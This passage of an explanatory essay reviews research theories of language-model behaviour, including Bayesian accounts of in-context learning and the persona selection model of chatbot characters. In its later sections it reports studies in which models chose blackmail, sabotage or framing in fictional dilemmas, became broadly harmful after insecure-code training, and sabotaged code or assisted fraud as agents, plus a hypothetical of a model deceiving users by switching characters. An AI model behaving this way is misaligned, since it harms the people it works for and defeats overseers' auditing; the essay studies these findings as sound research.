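| Decode rot-13 | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common version of the rules | 42% | Rare version | 23% |

GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of input probability on the cipher, which fits the prediction that this effect would be weaker. When GPT-4 was given a message in a cipher with the much rarer shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Poor spelling can't explain this error, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

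The scores are out of date because they come from June 2023 versions that answered without first reasoning in writing. When the same group tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 in 2024, it did far better, especially on rare versions of tasks. But it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a probable one, and it needed less written reasoning to reach such answers.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that one case would be harder than another, so better scores don't refute them. But once a model masters a task, its scores can't confirm the theory either, because the theory no longer predicts any difference in accuracy on that task.

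The results also probably have little to do with predicting the *next* word in particular. Training a system like Steerling-8B to fill in masked words should also make it favour ordinary sentences, and people too find a sensible sentence easier to remember than a shuffled one. McCoy and colleagues left out later stages of training because those stages were much shorter. That was a reasonable place to start in 2023, but developers have since expanded those stages, and a theory based on the training task now has to cover them.

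These experiments don't connect the theory to what happens inside a model. McCoy and colleagues state that they claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that computes the two factors in Bayes' rule, not that the model computes them.

### Tests designed for people

The same paper criticises the usual practice of studying language models with tests written for humans. Such tests show what models and people have in common, but they can miss weaknesses that people don't have. A test for humans would have no reason to check whether someone who can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, can also multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Given 328, GPT-4 did the conversion correctly but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the second calculation.

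Psychological tests have an additional problem, because they infer understanding from answers. In a standard test of whether someone understands false beliefs, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the question is what a person who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. A child who says "chocolate" probably understands that beliefs can be wrong. The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 also gave this answer, but still answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Both versions test the same understanding in a child, but a model trained on many descriptions of the original may answer it correctly only because it recognises the story.

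Newer models handle many such changes, so the example is weak evidence about their abilities, but the doubt about the method remains. Passing a false-belief test supports the claim that a model understands false beliefs only if the model also passes when the story's surface details change and when the correct answer is the opposite of the familiar one.

People and animals can also behave very differently when a task changes, so it would be unfair to count every such failure against a model. Carvalho and Lampinen collect examples. People remembered objects in a virtual home better after coming across them during a search than after trying to memorise them. Mice needed about 10,000 trials to reach 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice task, but they learned the way through a maze with 63 junctions after finding the reward about ten times. A theory of mouse learning based on the two-choice task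 would have made badly wrong predictions about the maze. Carvalho and Lampinen recommend testing a theory over the whole range of settings where it is supposed to hold, which applies at least as well to theories of language models.

### Learning from the prompt as inference

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives the most exact cognitive theory of it. The paper studies small transformers trained on artificial tasks, such as predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the colours of the earlier ones.

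There are two sensible strategies. A memorising predictor, M, stores the mix in each training urn and works out which one the balls come from. A generalising predictor, G, stores only how urns vary in general and estimates the mix in this urn from the draws. Suppose training used just two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red, and 60 of the first 100 balls are red. M assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. If G starts by treating every mix as equally likely, it gives 61/102, or about 60%. M's prediction is right if this is a training urn that happened to produce an unusual run, and G's is closer if the urn is new.

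The theory treats the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two:

prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G

The weight w is the probability that a rational learner would give to the memorising strategy after the same training. It rises when M has predicted the training data better than G has, and falls when M is more complicated, for example when there are many urns to remember. If w is 0.25, the transformer in the example should give red a probability of about 65%. The theory predicts both the network's output probabilities and how close those probabilities are to each strategy. According to the paper, it predicts both well across all the tasks and training conditions, including when the network's feed-forward parts are made larger or smaller.

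Some of this agreement would be hard to avoid. Training lowers the average of −log p, and no predictor can beat the correct Bayesian one on that measure. A network trained for long enough on a fixed set of urns should therefore approach M, whether or not "rational" is a useful description of it. Cases where a network behaves like G even though M would have scored better on the training data are more informative. The theory can explain these cases because it includes a penalty for complexity.

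*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a transformer with four predictors on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it.

| | Counts single states | Counts pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Works out which training source produced the sequence | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |
| Uses only frequencies in the prompt | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |

In the sequence A B A B A B, counting single states makes A and B equally likely to come next, while counting pairs favors A. The best strategy is 2-Mem for sources that appeared in training and 2-Gen for new ones. During training, the network's error levels off near that of one predictor before changing again, so the network seems to pass through distinct strategies. A weighted average is compatible with this pattern if the weight shifts quickly from near 0 to near 1.

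The earlier theory requires only the transformer's outputs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports four measurements of the network's attention patterns. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about strategies, because two networks could make identical predictions by different means, as the Clock and Pizza networks did with sums.

Both papers depend on knowing how the data arose. The researchers made the sequences themselves, so they could define the ideal memoriser and the ideal generaliser and compare the network with each. Nobody can define the ideal generaliser for internet text, so for a chatbot the theory is still a suggestive comparison without numbers.

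### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the model behind a chatbot learns to simulate many characters during its first stage of training, because predicting text requires it. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to represent his desire for the job. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine what users see. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to several writers from 2022 onwards.

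The theory predicts that if developers train a model to give answer y to prompt x, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would say y. Bayes' rule shows how large this effect might be. Suppose the model starts with a 2% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character puts an unrequested security flaw in code 50% of the time, and a decent one does so 1% of the time. One example of such code would raise the probability that the Assistant is malicious to about 51%. But if the user had asked for flawed code, and both characters would have supplied it 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 2% because the example doesn't favor either character.

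Experiments have found both effects. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the prompts in the same training data explicitly requested insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

These results are impressive, but other researchers had already published them when Marks and colleagues wrote. Explaining known results supports the theory less than predicting them would have.

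This theory is more closely linked to the inside of models than the others are. In GPT-4o, researchers found an autoencoder feature that became more active after training had made the model misbehave broadly. The feature also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up increased the misbehaviour, and turning it down reduced it. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activations with the Assistant at one end, near helpful professionals. This direction existed before the models were trained as assistants. Keeping the activations from drifting too far from the Assistant end roughly halved the share of harmful responses in two open models, with little or no loss on standard tests.

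Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. If features inherited from the first stage of training are easier to read than those that arise later, researchers will mostly find inherited ones.

### Emotions

Chatbots often express feelings that nobody obviously trained them to express. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if in a panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did. According to the character theory, this happens because the model predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would say, and a person might panic.

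*Whether, Not Which* (2026) tests part of this by looking for representations of emotion inside models. The researchers took passages based on clinical practice that convey emotion without emotional keywords, and trained simple classifiers to detect the emotion from the models' activations. The classifiers did equally well on models before and after assistant training, which rearranged how the models represented emotion but did not create the representation. The researchers also found that detecting the presence of emotion and identifying which emotion it is are separable.

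This is weak support for the persona selection model, though they regard it as direct. Novels, letters and forum posts are full of emotion, so we would expect a text predictor to represent it under almost any theory. The character theory also claims that the Assistant's own behaviour depends on the same representations. A classifier can't establish that, because a network may contain information it doesn't use. The experiment with GPT-4o's feature is a better kind of evidence, because changing the feature changed what the model did.

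### Mistakes no character would make

When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. People rarely contradict themselves like this about simple sums. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing, much as an author who thinks water boils at 50 °C can't portray a competent chemist. They give similar explanations for why models miscount letters and why meaningless strings of text can make a model comply with harmful requests.

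This may well be right, but each case needs separate evidence. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in a word because it lacks the information needed to count them, it should also miscount them when it writes dialogue for a spelling champion.

One of their own experiments is harder to explain with their theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to set one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. The heads task was a harmless problem about dice, and the tails task was to work out how best to poison a city's water. The text broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model leaned towards the outcome it preferred, while the version without assistant training gave the two outcomes nearly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences were therefore affecting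 the words the model wrote for the user.

Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations. The underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would want. All of these fit the results, so the experiment can't show how much of a chatbot's behaviour its character explains, and Marks and colleagues say they don't know.

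They also describe how a complete account of every character could still mislead. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lied, and an auditor who searched both characters for dishonesty would find none.

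### Training that spreads and training that doesn't

If a chatbot's behaviour comes from a character, improving the character should improve behaviour in situations the training never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time on average.

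| Training data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last row is striking because the training data was ordinary conversations in which someone else had the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This worked as well as 28 times as much training on near copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other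 than Claude, as one would expect if the earlier safety training had become tied to a character.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone, but their own checks suggest that the explanation is more complicated. To produce the advice, they had Claude draft an answer and then rewrite it to fit the relevant principles as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. So advice about dilemmas was not enough, and the benefit depended on something in the rewritten answers, which could be the reasons or some other aspect of their quality.

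The second row is hard to reconcile with the character theory in its literal Bayesian form. Suppose again that the model assigns a 2% probability to a malicious Assistant, and that a decent character behaves well in a dilemma 95% of the time and a malicious one 60% of the time. Ten independent examples of good behaviour would cut the 2% to about 0.02%. Kutasov and colleagues used about 10,000 examples, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. The model may have learned how to act in that sort of scenario without learning much about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating training as pure Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong.

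Seven months later, Lindsey, who co-authored the persona selection model, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This conflicts with Kutasov and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they also found poor generalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitation dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Several kinds of training data did work in their experiments, including advice, stories and documents about Claude's principles, but they used older models and relied mainly on one family of tests. Lindsey was describing what often happens, which allows for exceptions. Frontier models have also continued to fail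 in new ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents.

The two findings show that developers can't use the character theory to predict whether the effects of training on a given set of data will spread. The theory explains why effects spread when they do, and a defender can explain narrow effects by saying that the training taught a habit without changing the character. One approach to this problem is to teach the character first. Anthropic reports that training models to understand the document describing their intended behaviour improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

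### The search for the simplest rules

Before most of this work, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, complained that researchers had thousands of scattered observations about language models but no agreed list of what the models do. They imagined a company releasing the "Newformer", a model that beats every transformer and works on completely different principles. Studies of attention heads would not help explain it, but descriptions of behaviour, such as a tendency to repeat phrases or copy names from the prompt, would still give researchers somewhere to start.

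They asked for the simplest rules that predict the aspects of the output people care about, and gave a formula for comparing rules. For a model M and a proposed rule B, the best rule makes this total as small as possible:

length of B + α × (uncertainty about M's output that remains once B is known)

Both terms are measured in bits, and α sets the weight given to accurate prediction. If α is 1,000, a rule that takes 200 bits to state and removes half a bit of uncertainty from each output is worth including, because the weighted reduction of 500 bits exceeds the rule's length. The first term, which measures that length, rules out explaining a model with a copy of itself. The score also depends on which inputs are included. A rule based on grammar or topic might do well on normal text and fail on gibberish, and Holtzman and colleagues say that a rule meant to capture the full mechanism should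 cover both.

Their favourite example shows how a rule about a model's behaviour can help researchers find the mechanism behind it. In 2019, researchers noticed that transformers could correctly copy unfamiliar names from earlier in a text. Others looked for the parts responsible and found attention heads that copy. That led them to induction heads, which copy more abstract patterns and seem important for in-context learning.

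The rule that probable answers are easier for language models to produce is short and covers many tasks, but it predicts only which of two cases will be harder. The theory of in-context learning predicts whole probability distributions, but only for small networks on artificial data. The character theory covers almost everything a chatbot does, but researchers have no agreed way to turn "the sort of character who would say this" into a number.

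Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) comes closest to the compression Holtzman and colleagues had in mind. An earlier project had found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's responses, too many to reason about. The new study used 300,000 real conversations to reduce such values to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Researchers can use a few numbers to describe how two models differ, and Anthropic hopes eventually to trace those differences to differences in training.

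However, the four scales summarise what Claude has already said and do not identify anything inside it. To meet the standard of Holtzman and colleagues, someone would have to measure how much knowing a model's position on the scales reduces uncertainty about what it writes next, in conversations that were not used to build the scales.
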